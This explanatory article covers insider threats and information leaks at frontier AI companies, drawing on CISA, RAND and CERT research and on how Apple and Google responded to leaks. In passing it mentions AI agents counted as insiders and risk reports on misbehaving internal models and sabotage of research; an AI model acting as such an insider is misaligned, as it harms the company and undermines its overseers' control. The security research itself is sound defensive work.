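# Insider Threats and Information Leaks at Frontier AI Companies, and How They Change Security Decisions

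## Insiders, leaks and what an AI company has to protect

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation will harm it, deliberately, through carelessness or because an outsider has taken over their access. At frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable models, insiders may have access to the models, the unpublished methods behind them and internal arguments about how to use them. Losses range from the theft of trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect) to a chief executive's remarks being leaked to a newspaper. Some employees have also disclosed what they believed were dangers to the public. The companies have responded with investigations, dismissals and tighter limits on access, and staff and critics have asked whom those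 limits protect.

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, permission to use an organisation's resources or inside knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and a repair worker with a badge. It also includes a researcher who left last month and no longer has a login but still knows how the company trains its models. CISA revised its longer guide to insider threats in September 2026 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, added advice on remote work and on employees who leave on bad terms.

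The definition does not require bad intent. In the Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute's guide to insider risk, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) likewise describe people who use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in ways that could harm the organisation. They distinguish this threat from insider risk, which is the likelihood and severity of that harm. Until May 2023, NPSA, the UK government's authority on protective security, used "insider" only for someone who exploits legitimate access or intends to. It then removed malice from the definition, partly because its research pointed to harm from people who meant none, and partly because most other definitions were already based on access alone.

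An intentional insider tries to harm the company or profit at its expense. A careless insider ignores a rule or makes a mistake; CISA's examples include losing a storage device and mistyping an email address, which sends a sensitive document to a competitor. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, since an outsider has stolen the login and is using a legitimate account. A practitioner's comment in Security Magazine in September 2026 uses much the same categories. These categories overlap in practice. CISA warned in January 2026, according to MeriTalk, that simple human error can create weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and it also describes criminals who recruit an employee to work with them.

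The same comment in Security Magazine also counts AI agents that operate inside a company as insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) covers misbehaving models and disloyal people under separate headings. Limiting the word to people works better for questions about leaks and workplace policy, because an AI agent has no employment contract to break or job to lose.

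### Spying, stealing, leaking and whistleblowing

When an employee copies an internal document and sends it out of the company, the access log looks the same whether the recipient is a foreign intelligence officer, a new employer, a newspaper or a regulator. That is probably one reason companies tend to cover all four cases with one set of rules, though the acts have little else in common.

Espionage is the covert collection of information to give someone else, usually a foreign state, a military, political, strategic or financial advantage. Theft for gain benefits the thief, who may want money, a better job or a start-up. CISA counts it as theft even when the thief came up with the idea, which is awkward for researchers, who may well think of a method they invented as their own. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information to the press, a rival or the public, whatever the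 motive, and a person who talks to a reporter may gain nothing material from it. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel, or in a manner, that law or company policy may protect.

Official lists blur these distinctions. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security field, puts intellectual property theft and classical espionage in one category and insider trading under fraud. CISA separates theft from espionage, but it lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" beside terrorism and sabotage, and gives leaking as an example of how resentful employees retaliate. It has no category for whistleblowing, so even an engineer who gave a reporter solid proof of a skipped safety test would come under unauthorized disclosure.

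Distinguishing spies from would-be whistleblowers matters for security as well as fairness, because the remedies differ. A confidential reporting channel does nothing against a spy, but it may keep a worried engineer from calling a newspaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, accordingly places whistleblower reporting and protection among the security measures at the second of its five levels. At the fourth level, designed to protect against capable state agencies, it adds reviews of what staff publish, social media policies and a duty to report relationships. Those measures would restrict someone who wanted to warn the public as much as they would a spy. The levels are cumulative, so a company that followed the scheme would have its reporting channel in place before the restrictions, but nothing obliges a company to follow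 that order.

### What can get out

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and sets out security levels for defending against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are a discrete file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

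Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights and find them in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Some would take tens of thousands of lines of code to reproduce, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

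The two kinds of loss also differ in what the thief gets. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, whereas a competent laboratory can apply a stolen method to every model it trains afterwards. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before publication could have made each of its own models far more usable. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to exploit a method, and without them would have to sell it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the potential loss is considerable.

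Insiders can also do damage without taking anything out. Delaney and colleagues point to sabotage of research and to the misuse of internal models, some of which run without the safety filters that the public versions have. For leaks in the ordinary sense, the main assets are these:

| What can get out | Who wants it | What harm follows | Which control could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States, criminal groups, rivals | The holder can run the model and strip out its safeguards | Storage on guarded servers only; egress control (a limit on what data may leave a network, and how fast); two-person approval |
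| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals, states | Loss of a lead that may last for several generations of models | Compartmentation (limiting knowledge of a project to people cleared for it); careful exit procedures |
| Code | Rivals, states, hackers | Exposure of methods and of security weaknesses | Access by role; bans on removable storage; software that blocks copying |
| Product plans | Reporters, rivals, traders | Spoiled launches; trading on private knowledge | Short lists of people who need to know; trading rules |
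| Executives' remarks | Reporters, rivals, governments | Embarrassment; damaged negotiations | Smaller audiences; more guarded speech |
| Internal disputes | Reporters, regulators, the public | Loss of reputation and of trust among staff; sometimes a benefit to the public | Internal channels that staff believe in |

Technical controls are most effective at protecting weights and code. They do very little to prevent leaks of remarks and disputes, which anyone who was in the room can repeat from memory. A state that obtains weights may endanger people with no connection to the company, whereas an embarrassing quotation mainly hurts the company and its executives. A company that cites the danger of its technology to justify both kinds of secrecy overstates the case for keeping remarks and disputes secret.

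The twenty specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence, meaning bribery, pressure, planted job candidates and loose talk, as the greatest concern, though this ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. The companies themselves admit to gaps. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had made so far. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that AI laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the laboratories and help adapt personnel vetting to them.

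### How staff talk, and why so many could listen

Much of what leaks begins as ordinary conversation at work. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 essay, an engineer who had just left the company recalled that everything there ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service with shared channels. He received about ten emails in more than a year. Senior executives regularly joined the Slack discussions. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's research plan, colleagues told him there was none.

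He thought the looseness was productive because good ideas could come from anyone, nobody knew in advance which would work, and small groups started projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company settled on a launch, and when the Codex team ran short of people, two engineers from ChatGPT joined it the next day. This kind of work is easier when people can see what others are doing. The RAND paper on secrecy acknowledges that teams often need broad access to a training method in order to apply and improve it, and that researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. It also says that each additional person who works with a secret adds to the risk of losing it.

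Anthropic's case for openness has more to do with trust. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks to the staff for about an hour every two weeks at an all-hands meeting, working from a document of three or four pages. He also answers questions in his own Slack channel. In an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, when the company had 2,500 employees, he argued that among people you trust, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered". Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* describes how his long posts draw equally long replies, which together form a running archive of internal debate. That archive would be as useful to a reporter as it is to a new employee.

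For a long time the trust seems to have held. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only two of Amodei's long messages to staff that had leaked. One, from the summer of 2025, was about investors in the Middle East. The other, about a dispute with the Pentagon, was written in late February 2026 and leaked in early March. This count would miss leaks that were never published, but it is still evidence against the idea that a large audience must leak constantly. A low rate of leaks helps little, though, when the leaked message is damaging. In the February memo Amodei had called OpenAI's staff "gullible", and Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised within days of the leak.

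### From a leak to a change of policy

An apology repairs relations with outsiders but doesn't change a company's security. When a leak does change how a company runs, it tends to do so in one of four ways.

The company may investigate by tracing the leak, which means working back from what was published to the people who had access to it. This depends on records of who opened which file. A company without such records may start keeping them, so an inquiry into one article can lead to permanent monitoring. Some firms may go further and set a canary trap, in which each recipient gets a slightly different version of a text so that the published wording reveals the source.

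Managers may also narrow access by closing a channel, splitting a project into compartments or listing who needs to know. Of the options, this one most clearly hinders research. In the RAND scheme, the lower levels barely disrupt daily work, the third begins to constrain it noticeably, and the fourth and fifth would probably reshape how the organisation operates.

Or executives may say less without any new rule, by giving shorter talks or vaguer answers, or by not taking questions about strategy. Outsiders can hardly see this change, but employees can, and they lose the candour that Amodei credits with holding his company together.

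Finally, the company may write new rules, such as confidentiality agreements for a single project or a ban on personal devices, or punish someone, usually by dismissal. Either may deter the next leaker, but may also produce a chilling effect, in which staff keep silent about legitimate matters because they fear punishment. If that fear stops them from reporting faults internally, the company becomes less safe.

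### Stated, reported and inferred causes

When a company tightens its rules after a leak, the leak may not be the reason. Evidence that a leak caused the change falls into three grades of strength.

A cause is stated when the company gives it, as when a chief executive tells staff that question sessions will end because recordings reached the press. It is reported when informed people give it and the company does not. The former OpenAI engineer's account is a modest example. He says he regularly read news about the company in the press before it was announced internally, mentions the intense outside scrutiny, and continues, "As a result, OpenAI is a very secretive place." A cause is inferred when the only evidence is timing, as when a channel closes a week after a newspaper quoted from it and nobody explains why.

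A stated cause is the best of these kinds of evidence, though managers can use a leak to excuse a restriction they already wanted. A reported cause is only as reliable as the source's knowledge of the decision, and the engineer was describing the company's atmosphere and did not claim to have seen anyone set its rules. Inference from timing is the weakest, because AI companies have had many other reasons to restrict access. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year he describes, and few firms could triple in size and still let every employee see everything. Regulators have also pushed for tighter security. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to protect against insider threats. An inference from timing is somewhat stronger if the new restriction closely fits the leak, covering the same channel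 or team, and if rivals that had no leak made no such change.

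## What research had found about why insiders cause harm

The Carnegie Mellon institute that published Gardner and colleagues' guide to insider risk has collected cases of insider crime since 2002 through its CERT research programme. Much of what researchers know about why people turn against an employer comes from these cases, along with studies of convicted spies and of security failures at sensitive sites. None of the cases comes from an AI company, but the findings about resentment, resignation and badly handled dismissals probably apply to AI companies too. The findings about motive apply less well, because almost nobody in the cases was trying to inform the public.

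### Sabotage and revenge

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), conducted for the US Secret Service and CERT, examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002. In each, current or former staff or contractors used an American organisation's computer systems to sabotage the organisation or harm someone. The study left out thefts and crimes committed for money. The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and in the Secret Service's own fraud investigations, then worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

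Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the incidents. In 92 per cent, a specific event or series of events had triggered the insider's actions. The trigger was usually work-related: a dismissal (47 per cent), a dispute with a current or former employer (20 per cent), or a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). One company told the graphic artist who had built its website that it planned to suspend him. Later that day he logged in remotely, deleted information from the site and added his own text and images.

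Eighty per cent of these people had behaved in worrying ways beforehand, such as arriving late, doing poor work or arguing with colleagues, and in nearly all of those cases somebody at work had noticed. In almost a third of the incidents, someone else, most often a co-worker, knew something about what the insider was planning or doing.

Most of the saboteurs (59 per cent) had already left the organisation. In about a quarter of the cases, they could attack only because the employer had never closed their access. One organisation disabled a system administrator's account as soon as it dismissed him, but overlooked his remote connection through the firewall and did not change the master password. He made the system inaccessible for three days.

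Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) later modelled 54 sabotage cases, drawn from a pool of 150 insider crimes. According to an extract from CERT's guide to insider threats that InformIT published, one distinct pattern appeared in almost every sabotage case, but the researchers found no single pattern for theft.

### Two patterns of theft

In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) analysed 48 thefts of confidential or proprietary information, all prosecuted in US courts. They sorted the thefts into two types, with 27 attributed to an "entitled independent" and 21 to an "ambitious leader".

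The entitled independent acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. In CERT's model, an employee puts time into a product and comes to feel that it is partly theirs. Praise can strengthen that feeling. One of the researchers met a high-risk employee who had heard that his efforts saved the company "millions of dollars". The employer then refuses a raise, a promotion or a relocation, or threatens layoffs. The employee becomes less loyal and starts looking for another job. Once a competitor makes an offer, the employee has an obvious use for the employer's material. But over a third of this group had no specific plan and took the information in case they ever needed it.

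The evidence that these insiders felt entitled to what they stole is weaker than the name suggests. Moore and colleagues had interviews in only some cases. Otherwise they inferred the feeling from the fact that 60 per cent of the group had either helped develop what they stole or signed an agreement about who owned it. Signing an agreement that the employer owns something is weak evidence of feeling that you own it, and only 37 per cent had helped develop what they stole. There is stronger evidence that about three quarters of the group stole material from their own area of work, which they were usually fully authorised to see.

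An ambitious leader recruits other people to steal for a larger purpose. In about half of these cases, the insider planned to create a competing product or take clients away. Most of the rest were helping a new employer, and a few sold what they took. Promises mattered more than grievances in these cases. The head of one securities firm's public finance department had his staff collect documents, sent in resignation letters for himself and every recruit over a weekend, and started work with them at a competitor the following week. All twelve thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company fell into this group.

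| Share of cases | Entitled independents (27) | Ambitious leaders (21) | All (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole within own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Started stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
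| Stole within a month of resignation | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Lied to cover the theft | 22% | 43% | 31% |

In these figures, ambitious leaders were more likely than entitled independents to steal from their own area and to have helped create the material, but Moore and colleagues list the opposite hypothesis among their conclusions. The groups are so small that one person changes a percentage by four or five points, so neither the hypothesis nor the difference in the data deserves much weight.

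More than half of the thieves in CERT's collection of insider crimes took something within a month of resigning, compared with 9 per cent of all offenders in the collection. A company that checks the downloads of people who are about to leave therefore has a fair chance of catching a theft, but it would still miss much of what more patient thieves take. One insider, for example, passed documents to a competitor abroad for almost two years before she resigned.

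Three quarters of the thieves were still employed when they stole, whereas most of the saboteurs had already left the company when they acted. Closing accounts on an employee's last day therefore stops many saboteurs but very few thieves.

Dividing up access also gives people more chances to notice a theft, because the insider has to plan more, involve more people or make more requests. In just over half of the ambitious-leader cases, the main insider could see only part of the target and had to find a way to get the rest. One asked her supervisor to put her on a special project, weeks before she left the country with a company laptop. Where the researchers could tell who had discovered a theft, it was a non-technical employee 72 per cent of the time.

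### The critical path

In June 2015, Shaw and Sellers published *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The paper combined such findings with the histories of spies, saboteurs and violent insiders. It described a path of four steps that tend to come in roughly the same order and add to one another over time.

Insider harm begins with predispositions that people bring to the job. Shaw and Sellers list medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests. They cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had trouble with alcohol. Only a small minority of people with these characteristics ever harm an employer.

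Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial, then put pressure on those weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian US Army employee convicted of espionage, described the sudden death of his mother and then his wife's cancer, and said he did most of his spying during his wife's illness. In an unpublished analysis that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92 per cent of insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before they gave protected information to a foreign government.

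In the third step, the strain shows in concerning behaviour, such as a quarrel, a breach of security rules, unreported foreign travel or money trouble. Sometimes the behaviour hints at the eventual offence. Before Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010, she had posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility.

The fourth step is the organisation's response, which largely determines what happens next. Managers may miss the signs, ignore them or investigate badly. They may also make things worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor senior executives' communications. Several years later he began hacking into its systems. After he was caught, he said he did it because security staff had been abrupt, rude and angry with him. His account is weak evidence by itself, because offenders have reason to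 blame others, but it fits the large share of sabotage cases that followed a dismissal or a dispute.

Too mild a response is also dangerous. Manning's superiors took away her weapon after a violent episode but left her with access to classified systems while they planned her discharge. Both cases suggest that employers should remove access quickly and treat the person decently while doing so. Shaw and Sellers also stress that a good intervention, or some other mitigating factor, can take a person off the path altogether.

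They overstate the danger of dismissal in one place, attributing more than 80 per cent of sabotage against critical infrastructure to dismissed employees. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, 59 per cent of the insiders had left their organisations, and employers had fired slightly under half of those.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give points for each risk factor and compare the total with known cases, but they concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes how researchers and practitioners have developed the model over two decades, and includes "crime scripts", the steps by which insiders carry out an offence. Others doubt that one pathway is enough. *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) takes a "multiple pathway"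 approach to theft of intellectual property.

### Mistakes that organisations repeat

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) focused on the employer rather than the offender. They wrote for managers of nuclear sites and drew ten lessons from disasters at intelligence agencies, banks, military bases and elsewhere. Most of the lessons are phrased as assumptions a manager should not make.

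Several findings concern misplaced trust. Organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to believe that insider threats are a problem for other organisations. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, because she thought moving them would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of them assassinated her. Background checks cannot rule out insider harm, since an honest employee may act under threat. In the 2004 robbery of Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who could open the vault only by working together, and stole £26 million. AI companies that require two people to approve access to model weights rely on the same principle as that vault. Conspiracies are not especially rare, and made up about 10 per cent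 of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite.

Organisations may also fail to act on obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. The army kept the detailed files on his conduct at each base and destroyed them when he moved on. His formal evaluations were all positive. Two offices of a terrorism task force each believed that the other was watching his emails. Bunn and Sagan blame the incentives not to report a colleague and the restricted flow of information common in compartmentalised organisations. Compartmentation has this drawback for AI companies too, because it limits what any one manager knows about an employee in trouble.

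Bunn and Sagan cite CERT sabotage research in which 97 per cent of the insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers, and the organisation had ignored the signs. The 2005 study is less damning of employers. About 78 per cent of its saboteurs had drawn notice at work, and in roughly three quarters of the cases that caused concern, the behaviour had consequences for the insider. Many employers had evidently responded, but their response did not prevent the sabotage and in some cases may have provoked it.

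Other lessons are that managers should not rely on a single barrier, forget that insiders can study it, or assume that staff follow the rules. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed four fences and set off several alarms, but guards had stopped checking alarms because so many were false. Excessive rules add to the problem, because people who meet a senseless rule begin to treat all rules as optional. Roger Johnston, a security specialist, guessed that 30 per cent or more of the rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful.

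The remaining lessons are that morale matters, that insiders can cause harm without malice, and that prevention will sometimes fail. Bunn and Sagan think disgruntlement is fairly cheap to reduce, through action against bullying bosses and complaint procedures that produce results. Their examples of misguided insiders include Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to draw attention to its poor security. Their example of poor preparation for failure is a Japanese prefecture that replaced a nuclear accident drill with a heavy snow drill after the regulator advised that the original would alarm residents.

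Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because they ended badly. Many organisations must have made the same mistakes for years without a disaster, so the guide is more useful as a checklist for managers than as a measure of how dangerous each mistake is.

### Positive deterrence

If grievance drives a good part of insider harm, treating people well should reduce it. CERT researchers call this approach positive deterrence, in contrast to command and control, which relies on rules, technical limits, monitoring and punishment. They focused on perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe that their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

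*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) started with three incidents involving disgruntled insiders. It scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection with co-workers and perceived support. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. Two of the insiders had stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues throughout.

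The researchers then surveyed a group of practitioners who meet to discuss insider threats. One person answered for each organisation, and 23 of about 90 organisations took part, according to the slides for Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017). Respondents estimated how well supported staff felt, using an established set of 36 questions, and how often staff committed theft or sabotage by computer, using questions the researchers had written. Organisations with higher estimated support had lower estimated misbehaviour, and the correlation was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The correlation for perceived fairness was somewhat weaker.

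This is weak evidence for a management policy. The study did not ask ordinary employees how they felt. The same security specialist supplied both estimates, so one with a low opinion of the employer could have rated it poorly on both. A run of thefts might also come first and lead managers to impose harsher rules that staff resent. Moore and colleagues say they cannot generalise from the sample or show causation. They also built a simulation in which better support reduced incidents and costs, but it rests on assumptions they call arguable. The institute, which the US Department of Defense sponsors, paid for the project from internal funds.

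*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article by the same research group, cites the 2016 report for the claim that neglecting positive deterrence leads to higher rates of insider incidents, but the report could not establish causation. The article has stronger support when it draws on the wider psychology of work, where many studies link perceived support to less misconduct in general. It also describes a follow-up survey in which practitioners worried that heavy reliance on control would infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive away valued staff. Experiments on workplace monitoring test these concerns more directly than a survey of practitioners can.

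The practical proposals combine the two approaches. A company would monitor its staff but also give them more say over their work. It would punish violations but also offer a confidential grievance procedure, and its investigators would look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *A New Best Practice* (2018) proposed adding positive incentives to the center's standard advice. The case for them depends little on the 23 responses, because fair treatment costs little and has other benefits even if the correlation is spurious. Using positive incentives as a substitute for access controls would be dangerous, and none of these researchers suggests it.

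### Who is missing from the evidence

Most of the offenders in these studies were caught, and the 2011 theft study included only cases that had gone to court. Thieves who were never detected could be more careful, more senior or luckier. Uneven detection may partly explain the finding about resignation, since employers have more reason to examine the files of people who have just left. Keeney and colleagues point out that organisations also keep incidents quiet to avoid bad publicity, and warn that the cases in their study may not be representative.

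The warning signs are hard to use because the studies lacked comparison groups. Keeney and colleagues found that 80 per cent of saboteurs had been late, quarrelsome or otherwise troubling, but did not measure how many of the saboteurs' co-workers behaved the same way and never damaged anything. Since offenders are rare, a company that treated such behaviour as a sign of guilt would mostly accuse innocent people. Researchers who work backwards from a known crime will also tend to see earlier behaviour as a warning sign.

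Case files also cannot show how common insider incidents are. Researchers use surveys for that, and security companies paid for the two recent ones described here. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by the security vendor DTEX, covers 7,490 incidents in 2025 at 354 organisations. That is about 21 incidents each, although DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* gives an average of 25.4, of which 13.8 were due to negligence. Neither average describes a typical organisation, because every organisation in the sample had already had at least one material incident, according to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*. The count also includes outsiders who use stolen logins, according to *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026).

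The other survey comes closer to measuring how common insider breaches are. Ponemon's researchers found that 61 per cent of organisations had suffered breaches involving files in the previous two years because of negligent or malicious insiders, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*. OPSWAT, which specialises in protecting critical infrastructure, paid for that survey, and both surveys' sponsors benefit when insider risk looks large. The surveys are still useful for comparing carelessness with malice. In the DTEX study, negligence and mistakes cost the average organisation $10.3 million a year, and malicious insiders cost it $4.7 million.

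This research barely covers leaks to the press. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* groups unauthorised disclosure with sabotage, data theft and fraud as malicious incidents, so the total doesn't show how often staff talk to reporters. CERT's theft cases involve software, product designs, business plans and customer lists. Shaw and Sellers include Manning, but alongside Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780, and Aaron Alexis, who carried out the Washington Navy Yard shooting in 2013. Their model accounts for troubled personalities and problems at work, but not for disclosures that the public had good reason to want.

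An employee who leaks a memo because they think the company is misleading people about a danger may have no history of trouble, and the stressor may be the company's own conduct. Positive deterrence might not help much with such a person. In theory, it works by getting staff to adopt the organisation's goals as their own. At a company that says its goal is to make AI safe, the staff who believe in that goal most firmly may be the most willing to break confidentiality when they think the executives have stopped believing in it.

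## Before 2022: how Apple, Google and Facebook responded to leaks

Large technology firms dealt with leaks to the press for years before AI companies attracted the same attention. Apple kept most of its plans from most of its staff. Google let employees read almost everything and later withdrew some of that access. Facebook was nearly as open as Google, and when it began restricting access, it started with the subjects that had embarrassed it.

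### Apple

*With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) describes how engineers building a phone's camera at Apple may not know what the people building its operating system are doing. Apple separated its teams this way long before the leaks of the 2010s, but those leaks do explain some of the policing it added.

In 2010 an Apple employee left a prototype iPhone 4 in a bar, and it ended up with the technology site Gizmodo. In June 2017 David Rice, Apple's director of global security, told about 100 employees that his New Product Security team existed because someone had not reported the loss for three weeks. He said this at a confidential briefing on how to stop leaks. A recording of the briefing later leaked, and The Outline's *Leaked recording* describes it at length. Rice explicitly named the delay as the reason for the team, though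 he did so seven years later.

His team concentrated on factories in China, where outsiders offered workers as much as a year's pay for the metal backs of unreleased devices. By Rice's count, thieves took 387 backs in 2014, 57 in 2015 and only four of the 65 million Apple made in 2016. These are Apple's own figures, but few other figures compare a company's losses from year to year as it tightened its controls.

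Apple found it harder to stop employees from talking than to stop factory thefts. In 2016, for the first time, more leaks came from its campuses than from its entire supply chain. Rice thought a good deal had always leaked from the campuses and that the factory thefts had hidden it. Apple placed secrecy staff inside some product teams, and its investigators spent three years on one campus case. The people they caught differed from the vengeful saboteurs in the CERT studies. Lee Freedman, who ran the investigations, said some had leaked after a bad performance review, but many were simply excited about a product and said too much.

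Apple issued its best-known warning about leaks in spring 2018. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, had told a meeting of hundreds of engineers that some planned iPhone features would be late, and the news reached a reporter. Apple found and fired the source. It then posted a long memo telling staff that it had "caught 29 leakers" in 2017 and that 12 of them had been arrested. The memo soon leaked to Bloomberg, and Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018) reprinted the text.

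Apple's reasons were commercial, since a leak about a new product hurts sales of the current one, gives rivals longer to respond and reduces sales at launch. The threat of jail was less specific than it seemed. CNN (2018) noted that Apple did not say who had been arrested, and the 29 included contractors and people at suppliers as well as employees. The memo's single total did not distinguish smuggling parts out of a factory from describing a meeting to a reporter, which are very different acts.

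The stated reason for the dismissal was the leak from Federighi's meeting. The memo was a warning and changed no rules, and there is little sign that warnings worked. Bloomberg listed the products whose details had reached the press since the 2017 briefing, including the iPhone X, a new Apple Watch and an augmented-reality headset. The number of leakers caught doesn't show whether warnings worked, because better detection would raise it even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

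Chris Baker, a lawyer for an employee whom Google had fired over a leak, told Bloomberg that technology companies define confidential information so broadly that staff keep quiet even about things they are legally allowed to discuss. In 2017, Rice did tell his audience that they could talk about their pay or their "crappy" boss, and could go to law enforcement if the company was breaking the law. The 2018 memo, which went to far more people, did not include this reminder.

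### Google

Google, by contrast, began by making nearly all internal documents available to all staff, an idea its founders took from open-source software, where anyone may read and improve the code. A programmer working on search could borrow code from Maps or read another team's strategic plan. At a weekly meeting called TGIF, employees could ask the founders anything. A journalist who sat in on several of these meetings reported, in an account on MacSurfer, that Google told staff about its Chrome browser more than a year before launch and that the news did not leak.

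That trust broke down in the late 2010s, as staff campaigned against Google's work for the Pentagon, its work on a censored search engine for China, and its generous treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment. About 20,000 employees walked out over the treatment of those executives in autumn 2018. The same year Breitbart, a far-right news site, published a video of the TGIF, Google's all-staff meeting, held after the 2016 presidential election. In October 2019 the Washington Post reported on another TGIF, at which executives had defended hiring a former Homeland Security official.

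On 15 November 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff by email that TGIF, the weekly all-hands meeting, was "not working in its current form". The email leaked the same day, and The Verge's *Google is scaling back its weekly all-hands meetings after leaks* (2019) printed it in full. Pichai gave three reasons. Some people came to hear about products and others to get answers "on other topics". There was "a coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company" after every meeting. Only about a quarter of staff watched in any given week, compared with 80 per cent a decade earlier. From 2020 TGIF would be monthly and would cover product and business strategy, with questions on those topics only. Separate town halls would deal with workplace issues.

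Most reports said Pichai cut Google's TGIF meetings from weekly to monthly. The account on MacSurfer says they had already become fortnightly about a year earlier. If so, Pichai halved the number of meetings, and the narrower agenda was the bigger change.

Leaks were therefore one of three stated reasons for holding fewer meetings, and the other two would have been enough on their own. The new agenda is more revealing, because Pichai kept product plans and business strategy for the meeting with the largest audience and moved the contentious subjects elsewhere. A company worried about trade secrets would be unlikely to do that. The change is equally consistent with wanting to stop embarrassing leaks and wanting to stop embarrassing questions.

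Pichai defended the change by saying that leaks had made it harder to use TGIF for "candid conversations on important topics". His argument is reasonable, because executives who expect their answers to appear in the press will say only what a lawyer would approve, which makes the meeting of little use. In a Washington Post report carried by NDTV, staff who opposed the change called it one more obstacle to raising concerns in front of executives, since it came after Google had begun monitoring internal forums and discouraging talk of politics at work.

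Google was also restricting access to documents. In the same week, Kent Walker, its top lawyer, reminded staff to open "need-to-know" documents only if their work required it. He mentioned recent leaks to the press, but his main argument was that a company of more than 100,000 people could not give everyone full context on everything. He also said the rule had existed since Google's early days, but longtime employees said they remembered otherwise. Some programmers protested by building a tool that automatically emailed Walker whenever a participating colleague opened any document.

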